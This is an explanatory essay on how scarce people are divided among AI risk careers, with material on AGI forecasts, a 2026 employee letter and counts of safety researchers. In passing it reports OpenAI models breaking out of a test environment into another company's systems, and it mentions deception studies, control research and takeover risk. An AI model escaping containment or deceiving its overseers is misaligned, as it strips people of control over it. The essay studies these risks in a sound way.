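# Allocating scarce talent to AI risk work

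## What has to be decided when few people work on AI risk?

People who work on AI risk try to keep very capable artificial intelligence from killing or disempowering much of humanity. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter in the career guide of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their jobs, puts the number working on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and containing them if they don't) at around 1,000. With so few people, where each of them works matters a good deal.

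Suppose a good software engineer who is worried about AI has three job offers. A safety research team wants her to build and run experiments on AI models. A member of a legislature wants someone on staff who understands the technology before the office starts drafting a bill. A friend has money for a programme to train newcomers to the field and needs someone to run it. She can take only one of these jobs, and all three employers will sincerely tell her that they badly need people like her.

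### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most human work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, and each survey on when AGI will arrive uses its own. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, for instance, applies the term to AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, or at least the most economically valuable kinds, a definition that excludes manual work.

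Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It needn't involve deeper insight than a person could have. 80,000 Hours points out that AIs about as clever as people could still outstrip them by thinking many times faster, or by copying themselves and sharing whatever one copy learned.

A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they give to AI of a stated level arriving by certain dates, such as a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. People often quote only the median, which in this example is 2034. According to 80,000 Hours, the median estimate for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five years away.

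An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One such risk is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the future from humans, against human wishes. AI could also contribute to an existential catastrophe without taking over. For example, a dictator could use obedient AI to hold power forever, or someone could use AI to help engineer a pandemic that kills everyone.

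### What the work consists of

Technical safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems safe or to measure whether they are. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, first published in 2023, places it on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical teams experiment on existing models. They might train a model to be deceptive to study how deception arises, examine the inside of a neural network to find out why it gives the answers it does (interpretability), or design safeguards meant to hold even when the model is unsafe (control). In 2023 this work involved a lot of programming. Theorists reason about systems that don't exist yet, and spend much of their time proving theorems or looking for properties that a safe algorithm should have. Research leads choose the questions and manage the team, while contributors carry out the research. The engineer would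 probably start as a contributor.

Governance work is research and practical work on the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how AI is built and used. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* describes how researchers in the field work out which policies would reduce the largest risks, which of those could pass, and how anyone would enforce them. Some do technical studies for policymakers, on computing power or information security, and some forecast where AI is heading. This research can be slow to influence policy. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, took up AI policy in 2019, when most policymakers weren't thinking about it, and later testified to Congress about export controls on hardware. Several experts warned 80,000 Hours that much governance research may prove useless, and even after a law passes, it is hard to tell whether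 a given paper made any difference.

The engineer's second offer is a more practical kind of governance work. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* explains that in Congress, a lawmaker's personal staff handle work ranging from constituents' problems to a portfolio of policy areas, while committee staff specialise and write more of the legislation. Both spend their days briefing people, following up, and building enough trust that a busy politician will adopt their view. The jobs are nearly always partisan. State legislatures move faster than Congress and have fewer applicants, though federal law could override what they pass.

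Advocacy is the part of governance work that tries to persuade officials, companies or the public to adopt a policy. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* describes a week that might include meeting legislators' staff, negotiating a joint position with other groups, and running a call-in campaign with volunteers. One expert quoted there tells people who want to work in policy to stop treating the 50-page paper as the goal: "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." California's SB-53, a 2025 law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety protocols and report catastrophic incidents, shows how long advocacy can take. Its sponsor's first AI bill passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. SB-53 was the second attempt, and it became law after hard bargaining among the industry, the governor's office, the sponsor and the advocacy groups supporting the bill.

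The engineer's third offer is in field-building, which means recruiting, training, connecting and supporting people who will do the work (some funders call it capacity-building). According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, there is no standard job. A field-builder might write a curriculum and teach it, match beginners with mentors, manage researchers, or arrange the catering for a conference. The appeal is that an hour spent this way may lead to many hours of other people's work. It can also do harm, if the people it reaches end up in less useful jobs than they would have found for themselves, or if a clumsy introduction puts off somebody very able.

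These organisations need people to run them. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes chief operating officers who set up hiring and pay, chiefs of staff who take over projects from an executive, recruiters, and research managers who plan projects and review papers without knowing the subject as deeply as the researchers.

Grantmakers decide which projects get philanthropic money, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* stresses that much of the job is looking for founders who have not applied. *Day in the Life* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, describes a recent Tuesday for one grantmaker, Trevor Levin. He had a short meeting with his manager, an hour's call with an applicant for a large grant, and a couple of hours of email. After lunch he spoke to another funder about looking into a project together, agreed with a grantee on what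 would count as success, and spent two hours writing up a grant so that the people who approve it could follow his reasoning.

80,000 Hours exists to steer people into careers like these, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving. That is some reason to discount its claims about how urgently people are needed for each kind of work, though little reason to doubt its descriptions of the daily work.

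### The value of one more person

To choose among these activities, the engineer needs to know the marginal value of each, which is the good done by adding one more person to those already working on it. She doesn't need to know which activity matters most, because even the most important one can be a poor place for the next recruit if many people already work on it.

The usual reason to expect more from an extra person in a small field is diminishing returns. The first people into a field take the easiest useful projects, and later arrivals get what is left. A common model is that each doubling of the workforce solves about the same additional share of the problem. Going from 100 people to 200 then achieves about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so the average newcomer in the smaller field achieves about ten times as much as one in the larger field.

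How people are spread across jobs can matter as much as how many there are. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, runs a fellowship for people who want policy roles. 80,000 Hours reports that one round drew thousands of applications, while the institute's advertisement for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants. The next capable person could therefore do more good as the administrator, even though fellows may well matter more than administrators overall.

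People who compare whole problems in this spirit mostly use a three-part test of importance, tractability and neglectedness. The EA Forum's entry on it credits Holden Karnofsky with the first version, around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt with a quantitative one in late 2014. Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved. Tractability is how many percentage points you solve for each 1 percent increase in the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person (or dollar) increases those resources. Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel:

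(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more people) × (% more people ÷ one person) = good done per extra person

Suppose fifty researchers study disease A, and a cure would save a million years of healthy life. Five thousand study disease B, where a cure would save five million. For either disease, 1 percent more researchers would solve another 0.1 percent of the problem.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
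|---|---|---|
| Importance: healthy years per 1% solved | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more researchers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more researchers per extra person | 2 | 0.02 |
| Healthy years per extra researcher | 2,000 | 100 |

The next researcher does twenty times as much good on the smaller problem.

The test works less well on AI risk, which is not as tidy a problem. *ITN 201*, an essay on how such estimates go wrong, lists several mistakes that apply here. One is to count importance broadly and effort narrowly, by including all the harm AI might do but only the people with "AI safety" in their job description. 80,000 Hours suspects that a 2025 count of 1,100 people is too low for this sort of reason, and thinks the true figure is a few thousand. On the doubling model, if the field is three times as large as you thought, the next person is worth a third as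 much.

Another mistake is to define the problem too broadly. Suppose a project to vaccinate 100 people redefines its mission to include 100,000 more who live in a war zone and whom nobody can reach. Its importance rises about a thousandfold. If the estimator follows a common rule of thumb that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100, the project now looks at least ten times better, though the money would go to the same 100 people. Counting the fate of distant galaxies among the stakes of AI work, with no plan for affecting it, is the same mistake. A single approach may also be limited in how much it can achieve. According to the essay, for example, technical alignment research could never reduce the danger from rogue AI to roughly zero, whatever anyone spent on it.

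A more basic objection is to the assumption of diminishing returns itself. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruistic work than among firms in a market, and that returns may even increase. A lone AI specialist in a capital city, for instance, may achieve nothing until there are colleagues to draft a bill, find supporters for it and answer the press. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* accepts that returns can increase, especially within organisations, but expects diminishing returns to be the norm. That seems right for a field as a whole, but is much less certain for a small team.

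The test is also limited because all three of the engineer's offers aim to prevent the same catastrophe, and its size doesn't help her choose between them. It would be better for her to ask directly what one more person would accomplish in each place, as *ITN 201* also suggests.

### Who is deciding

The decisions discussed so far are those of one person with one career. A funder, or a community that tries to coordinate, has to decide how to divide many people and a lot of money among all the kinds of work at once. Given the same facts, it can reach a different answer from the individual without either being wrong.

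Advice that is right for one person can be wrong if everyone follows it. Suppose 200 people do research and 20 run training programmes, that the two activities are equally important and equally tractable, and that the doubling model holds. (These numbers are invented too.) The next person would do ten times as much good in training as in research, so an adviser with one client should send her into training. But a funder about to bring in 400 people should send 290 into training and 110 into research, which would bring each group to 310.

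Averages also leave out an individual's circumstances. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, which alone may settle the second offer. 80,000 Hours noted in May 2026 that the same effort can have very different effects depending on whether it comes from a new graduate or a senior official. It also considers fit so important that a person can do more good on a problem they rank lower if it suits them well enough. Its page on advocacy cites a survey of AI safety leaders who picked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance, but it recommends the career only to people whom it suits especially well.

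A funder can help create jobs, while an engineer looking for work has to choose among those that exist. Abbey Chaver's first project at Coefficient Giving was to list the kinds of security research that seemed most needed for AI, estimate how many people were working on each, and look for people to fill the gaps. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that many critical gaps have drawn no good applications, so his staff have shifted towards strategy and headhunting. A funder can also tolerate more failures. One great success among thirty grants may make up for the other twenty-nine, whereas the engineer has perhaps a few years to try something and must live with the result.

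### What the choice turns on

The engineer's choice depends partly on facts about the world, such as how likely superintelligence is and how soon it could arrive. If AGI is two years away, a training programme whose graduates need three years to become useful is worth very little. If it is fifteen years away, the programme might achieve more than anything she could build herself. Her choice also depends on how bad a takeover would be compared with the other harms that compete for her time, and on whether the tighter constraint is a lack of methods for making AI safe or a lack of laws requiring anyone to use them.

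Other questions are how many people already work on AI risk, what jobs they do, which skills they are short of, and whether AI systems could supply those skills before a newly trained person does. If the research team's offer comes from a company building advanced AI, there is also the question of whether joining would reduce the danger or add to it.

The rest are about her. If she turns down the research job, somebody else might take it and do it nearly as well. Her counterfactual impact there, the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise, would then be small. And even if she is the better programmer of the two friends, she may be the right one to run the training programme, provided she gives up less by doing so than anyone else would.

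## How many people think superintelligence is possible and near?

Someone who changes career to work on AI risk usually believes that people can build superintelligence, that they may do so soon, that the result could be catastrophic, and that she ought to help prevent it. Holding the first belief doesn't imply holding the other three. A person can think superintelligence is possible but not expect it this century, or expect it by 2030 and look forward to it. Plenty of people who worry about it have ordinary jobs and don't plan to leave them.

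### Whether it is possible

Pollsters rarely ask whether superintelligence is possible. The closest recent question appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events) estimated how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer in both groups was 80 percent. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as the human.

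AI could meet that threshold without being superintelligent. Another of the institute's questions bears more directly on superintelligence. It used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, and level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. On average, experts put a 35 percent chance on AI being at level 8 in 2040 and an 11 percent chance on level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. On average, then, both groups thought it unlikely but possible that AI would be at level 10 in 2040.

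### When it might arrive

Opinions vary more when people have to name dates. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 results. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with those of US adults. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the paper (2026) gives both sample sizes.

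| Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, from a sample of 2,778 (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Other researchers in the same sample | October 2023 | When will every occupation be fully automatable? | 10% chance by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
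| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, in what year will that happen? | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
| 1,334 Anthropic staff (Sacher and colleagues) | August 2026 | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes |
| 10,980 US adults (Sacher and colleagues) | August 2026 | The same | 39% yes |

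The first two rows show how much the wording of the question matters. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet the researchers asked about occupations gave a date 69 years later than those asked about tasks. Many of them probably had no worked-out date in mind and reacted to whatever the question made them picture.

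The 2050 figure is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks only 80 percent likely. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' overall probability for 2050 is nearer 40 percent than 50. Their conditional probability reaches 75 percent in 2065, and a straight line between the two dates puts even odds overall at about 2057, though this is rough because medians don't combine exactly. However, panelists were predicting when the others would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives. A discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to the way it had presented a question of this kind.

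Medians hide the earlier possibilities as well. The 2023 researchers are famous for 2047, but they also gave a 10 percent chance to 2027. For somebody choosing a career, a 10 percent chance of something that large within four years may matter more than the median. (The philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning around a broad range of dates.)

The Anthropic question is much easier to say yes to than any of the others, because a system could make one great discovery and still be hopeless at running a company or at most other things. The 91 percent figure also covers only staff who chose to answer, and they may differ from those who didn't. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a LinkedIn count of 5,567 Anthropic employees in July, which would mean that about a quarter of the company responded. The share of all staff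 who expect a Nobel-level discovery would be 22 percent if every non-respondent disagreed and 98 percent if every one agreed, though neither extreme is likely.

AI company staff are also self-selected, since people join partly because they expect a lot from AI. They also watch it work on hard problems every day, which most people don't, so their optimism may reflect bias, information or both. Over half of the responding staff expect AI to be capable of at least 80 percent of their present work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that this relationship is about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do.

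All of these dates have changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

### How the forecasts have done

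Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran a newer survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems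 with checkable answers, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The newest forecasts are also going out of date quickly. In the spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the length of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were between 3 and 3.5 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

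Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, compared with an actual score of 40.7. Their forecasts were fairly close on two other tests and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Most of the forecasters in Todd's review also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

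Todd's misses may also share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd admits to often forecasting a pace between the old trend and the new one. That one mistake could have made several forecasts too slow, including the two clear misses, on FrontierMath and a coding test. On revenue, Todd may turn out to have been too optimistic. Still, the people who gave 2050 as their median belong to a panel that has mostly underestimated the pace of progress, and they answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. That is a decent reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it isn't proof, because AGI in the institute's sense requires AI to beat professionals in every non-physical occupation, and high benchmark scores have not yet led to large effects on the economy.

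Todd's scoring is very weak evidence about who is right about risk, because how fast an AI's scores rise is a different question from whether a very capable AI would do what people intend. For example, Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, and Anthropic's revenue has run well ahead of what the scenario had for the largest company. In one of the scenario's two endings AI kills nearly everyone, and good guesses about speed and revenue don't make that ending any likelier. The company leaders who forecast well are themselves building the systems. Fast progress does matter for risk if safety research needs a certain number of years, because the research is then less likely to be ready in time.

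### Whether it is dangerous

In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks should get higher priority. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. This makes bias from the traits they could compare less likely, but people who worry about AI may still have been more likely to fill in a survey about it.

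In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems (reported in Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Some of them may have had lost jobs or cyberattacks in mind, so the result doesn't show how many fear extinction.

Among the public, pessimism about AI often goes with low expectations of it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 42 percent of the public expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. Yet the public also expects slower progress than either group. The gap between experts and the public is wider on jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73 percent of experts expect AI to have a good effect on jobs, compared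 with 23 percent of the public. So the people who think AI is dangerous are not simply a subset of those who think powerful AI is near.

People in and around government are also uneasy. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy specialists for *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* (2026), and nearly all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI, though they agreed on little else. It is harder to find out what legislators believe than what they sign. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to pace frontier development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These lawmakers had already made AI safety their cause, so their letter is weak evidence of what their colleagues believe.

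### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI advancing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work.

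The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The timing may have helped bring in signatures, since OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

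The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). In the early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind, based on headcounts from LinkedIn. Staff who had not signed did not necessarily disagree, because the count was taken on the evening of the first day. Senior people were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. Those who signed included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

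How strongly a signature indicates someone's views depends partly on how risky it was to sign. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording. Employees of either company who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their employer, which took little courage. But 267 of the 1,134 signatories on a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous, so some evidently thought signing was risky. The signatories also include a recruiter and an account executive, so not all of them are researchers.

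The signatories disagree about a great deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI sees a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that the world must coordinate to slow. His OpenAI colleague Vie McCoy opposes stopping and expects many beautiful futures. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that readers can take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while signatories have extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the vagueness was deliberate, but defends it as necessary to get so many people to sign.

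A signature is good evidence that someone working close to the technology thinks losing control of it is plausible enough to prepare for. It doesn't show when they expect superintelligence, how likely they think disaster is, or whether they would change jobs because of the risk.

People outside the companies have called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a 2025 letter calling for this ban, with over 50,000 signatories.

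### Counting the convinced

No single number is defensible, because the count depends heavily on what people must believe to be included. If expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is enough, the count is about 105 million in the United States, or 39 percent of its roughly 270 million adults. If people must also think that superintelligence could arrive within 20 years and might be catastrophic, the count is unknown, because nobody has asked a representative sample that combined question.

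The evidence allows only a rough estimate of between tens of thousands and tens of millions of people worldwide. Most of the 50,000 people who signed the 2025 letter presumably think superintelligence is possible and dangerous, and many of them must also think it is fairly near, since otherwise a ban could wait. That suggests at least tens of thousands of people hold all three beliefs. If one in ten of those 105 million Americans held them (an invented fraction), there would be over ten million in the United States alone.

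Many AI researchers hold the three beliefs, or at least take them seriously as possibilities. Whichever end of the range is closer to correct, the biggest drop in numbers comes either at the fourth belief or at acting on it, since 80,000 Hours thinks only a few thousand people work on the problem.

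## How many people work on reducing the risk?

The best-known count of people working on AI risk is by Stephen McAleese, who posts on the forum LessWrong. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives about 300 people in technical research and 100 in other safety work in 2022. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 600 and 500 as of September 2025. Both of 80,000 Hours' headcounts rely on this second count, so their accuracy depends partly on how he made it.

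### How McAleese counted

The unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on safety count as one FTE.

McAleese began by listing organisations. He found them through web searches, an AI research tool and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. The 2025 list has 70 entries for technical work, ranging from Google DeepMind to individuals working alone, and 49 for governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. For each one he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published research, and estimated how many FTEs went into safety. He describes the result for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The guesses add up to 604 technical FTEs at organisations still active in 2025 and 500 non-technical ones, or about 1,100 in all. (About 80 of the 500 are at groups he labels as advocacy.)

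Finally, McAleese fitted a growth curve. He took the year each organisation started, assumed it had always been its current size, and added up the FTEs for each year since 2010. An exponential curve with growth of 21 percent a year fitted the technical totals best. At that rate, the number doubles about every 3.6 years. His 2022 post had forecast that the field could have 1,000 technical researchers by the end of the decade, and the new curve reaches that number around spring 2028.

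For non-technical work, a straight line fitted the data well, and McAleese gives a growth rate of roughly 30 percent a year. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage rate falls as the field gets bigger, and the 30 percent figure can't be converted into a doubling time.

### Who is missing

The list covers organisations that someone searching for AI safety would find. A staff member at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, objected that a lot of safety research happens in places that don't call it AI safety, especially universities. Many Chinese groups were also missing, including some that do use the label. McAleese agreed that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations. The count therefore leaves out, for example, an academic who splits their time between ordinary tests of language models and new alignment methods.

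The guesses for listed organisations can be far off too. McAleese gave CHAI 10 FTEs, while the member of staff put the figure at about 18. After the 2022 post, McAleese's best guess had been 25, with a range from 5 to 50, because he was counting CHAI's graduate students and interns as full-time researchers. Some of the variation comes from definitions, since the total for any university group depends heavily on whether doctoral students count.

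The counts of company staff are also weak. The 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, which make up 15 percent of the technical total. One reader thought DeepMind's team alone had passed 40. McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full-time, and accepts that many other employees may work on it some of the time. If one in twenty of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees worked on safety (an invented share), that would be 280 people, seven times the number on the list.

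Some errors make the count too high. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work bears on the risks from very advanced AI. The technical total also includes 38 FTEs at MATS and Constellation, a research centre, and some of those people presumably support researchers instead of doing research. The undercounts are probably larger, though, because anyone can check a listed organisation and object that its figure is too high, whereas people at an unlisted one may never hear of the count.

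Such totals are uncertain. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reworked McAleese's earlier data and estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that there were between 110 and 552 technical FTEs, with a mean of 267. If the 2025 figure of 604 is uncertain in the same proportion, the true number could be from about 250 to 1,250.

### Why 400 to 1,100 is not a growth rate

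It is tempting to compare the two totals and conclude that the field nearly tripled in three years, which would be growth of 40 percent a year. But the two counts used different lists. The one from 2025 includes organisations that already existed in 2022 and that McAleese had not counted then. His 2025 tables give the year in which each organisation started, so you can work out what the newer list implies for 2022:

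| | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as McAleese estimated it then | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2022, worked out from the 2025 list | 386 | 294 | 680 |
| 2025, from the 2025 list | about 600 | about 500 | about 1,100 |

Based on the newer list, the field grew by about 17 percent a year. That is probably too low, because the calculation gives every organisation its 2025 size in 2022, when many must have been smaller. The same assumption produces an estimate of about 50 technical people in the field in 2015. Someone who was around at the time remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Growth since 2022 was probably between 17 and 40 percent a year, and the two lists don't support a much narrower range.

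In a reply to a forum question, *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*, McAleese said his 2022 model showed the number of technical researchers growing by 28 percent a year, which means doubling in 2.8 years. The 2025 post has higher figures for the early years, which makes the fitted curve flatter, so the drop from 28 to 21 percent is no evidence that the field has slowed down. In the same reply, he suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than the new organisations had. If so, a list of organisations would understate growth as well as size.

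A reader of the 2025 post noticed that McAleese had consistently revised his counts for past years upward, as if he kept finding people who had already been working on safety for years. The reader suggested that, if this pattern continues, the true figure for 2025 could be 50 to 100 percent higher than his count. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from a change of method. His old model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size, which gave lower counts for the early years. This weakens the reader's argument but doesn't refute it, because McAleese also said that he had added more organisations.

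### A thousand or a few thousand

80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and elsewhere that a few thousand work on all the most important risks from AI. Both estimates can be true because the larger one also includes people who work on laws, on the misuse of AI to make weapons, and on AI-enabled seizures of power. It estimates that only tens of people focus directly on seizures of power, so most of the difference must come from governance, work on misuse, and people whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organisations.

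Neither figure is an independent check on McAleese's count. 80,000 Hours cites his count of 1,100 as the source for its 1,000, but nearly half of those people do policy, advocacy or other non-technical work. Uncorrected, his count includes about 600 people doing technical research of all kinds, and fewer working on alignment and control alone. If the reader's correction is right, the technical total for 2025 was between 900 and 1,200, so 1,000 would be about right. The same correction raises the whole field to between 1,650 and 2,200. Fifteen months of growth at 21 percent a year would then bring it to between 2,100 and 2,800 by December 2026, or "a few thousand". The figures are therefore consistent only if we accept one reader's guess about how much one list leaves out.

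80,000 Hours estimates that governments and grantmakers provide up to about $1 billion a year for alignment and control. Split among 1,000 researchers, that is $1 million each, which seems high even allowing for computing costs and support staff. Either the real spending is well below $1 billion (80,000 Hours says it used an upper estimate) or the money supports more people than the headcount includes.

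### Signs of growth since the count

Nobody seems to have published a newer headcount. The best recent evidence is a count of papers. Researchers had an AI model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences and label those about AI safety. They found 48 in 2022, or 1 percent of all accepted papers. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, they found 999, or 8.3 percent.

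They then searched the full text of 954 of the 2026 papers for links to known safety organisations and funders, and found them in only 150. They think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Even so, most of the safety research at these conferences now seems to come from people outside the dedicated organisations and funders, and these are the people McAleese is most likely to have missed.

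The number of researchers has probably not risen twentyfold along with the number of papers. Some people who used to publish on other subjects may now write one safety paper a year, and work that once appeared only on blogs may now go to conferences. The label is also broad, covering 298 papers on adversarial robustness (keeping models reliable when someone feeds them misleading inputs) but only nine, over the whole period, on control (containing an AI that is trying to escape). The field is large if you count everyone who has written a paper on getting chatbots to break their rules, but still tiny if you count only people working on control.

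There is less evidence on how many people work on AI governance. McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the increase may be due to the label becoming fashionable.

### Compared with the people building AI

The best estimate of how many people develop AI comes from *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which put the number in the United States at about 519,000 in March 2026. This includes people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, but not those who only use AI tools in other jobs. CSET built a classifier to recognise development jobs in advertisements, then estimated the number of workers from a dataset of employee profiles. The United States alone has about 470 of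 these workers for each of the 1,100 people McAleese counted worldwide, or about 170 for each person working on AI risk if there are 3,000 of them.

Most of the 519,000 probably don't work on the most advanced systems. The figure would include someone who fine-tunes a model to sort insurance claims. 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI, which is at most ten for each of the 1,000 people in alignment and control. This ratio is a better way to judge whether safety research can keep up, even though it rests on rougher numbers, because both groups study the same kind of system.

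It is unclear whether the gap is widening. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with McAleese's estimate of 21 percent for safety researchers. But the rising share of safety papers suggests the gap is narrowing.

For comparison, 80,000 Hours cites the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, which has between 3,000 and 4,000 employees. If "a few thousand" is right, this one charity employs about as many people as work on the main risks from AI. Its staff presumably include fundraisers and people who look after land, so the figure is a poor measure of environmental research, but it does show that environmental work as a whole is many times larger than work on AI risk.

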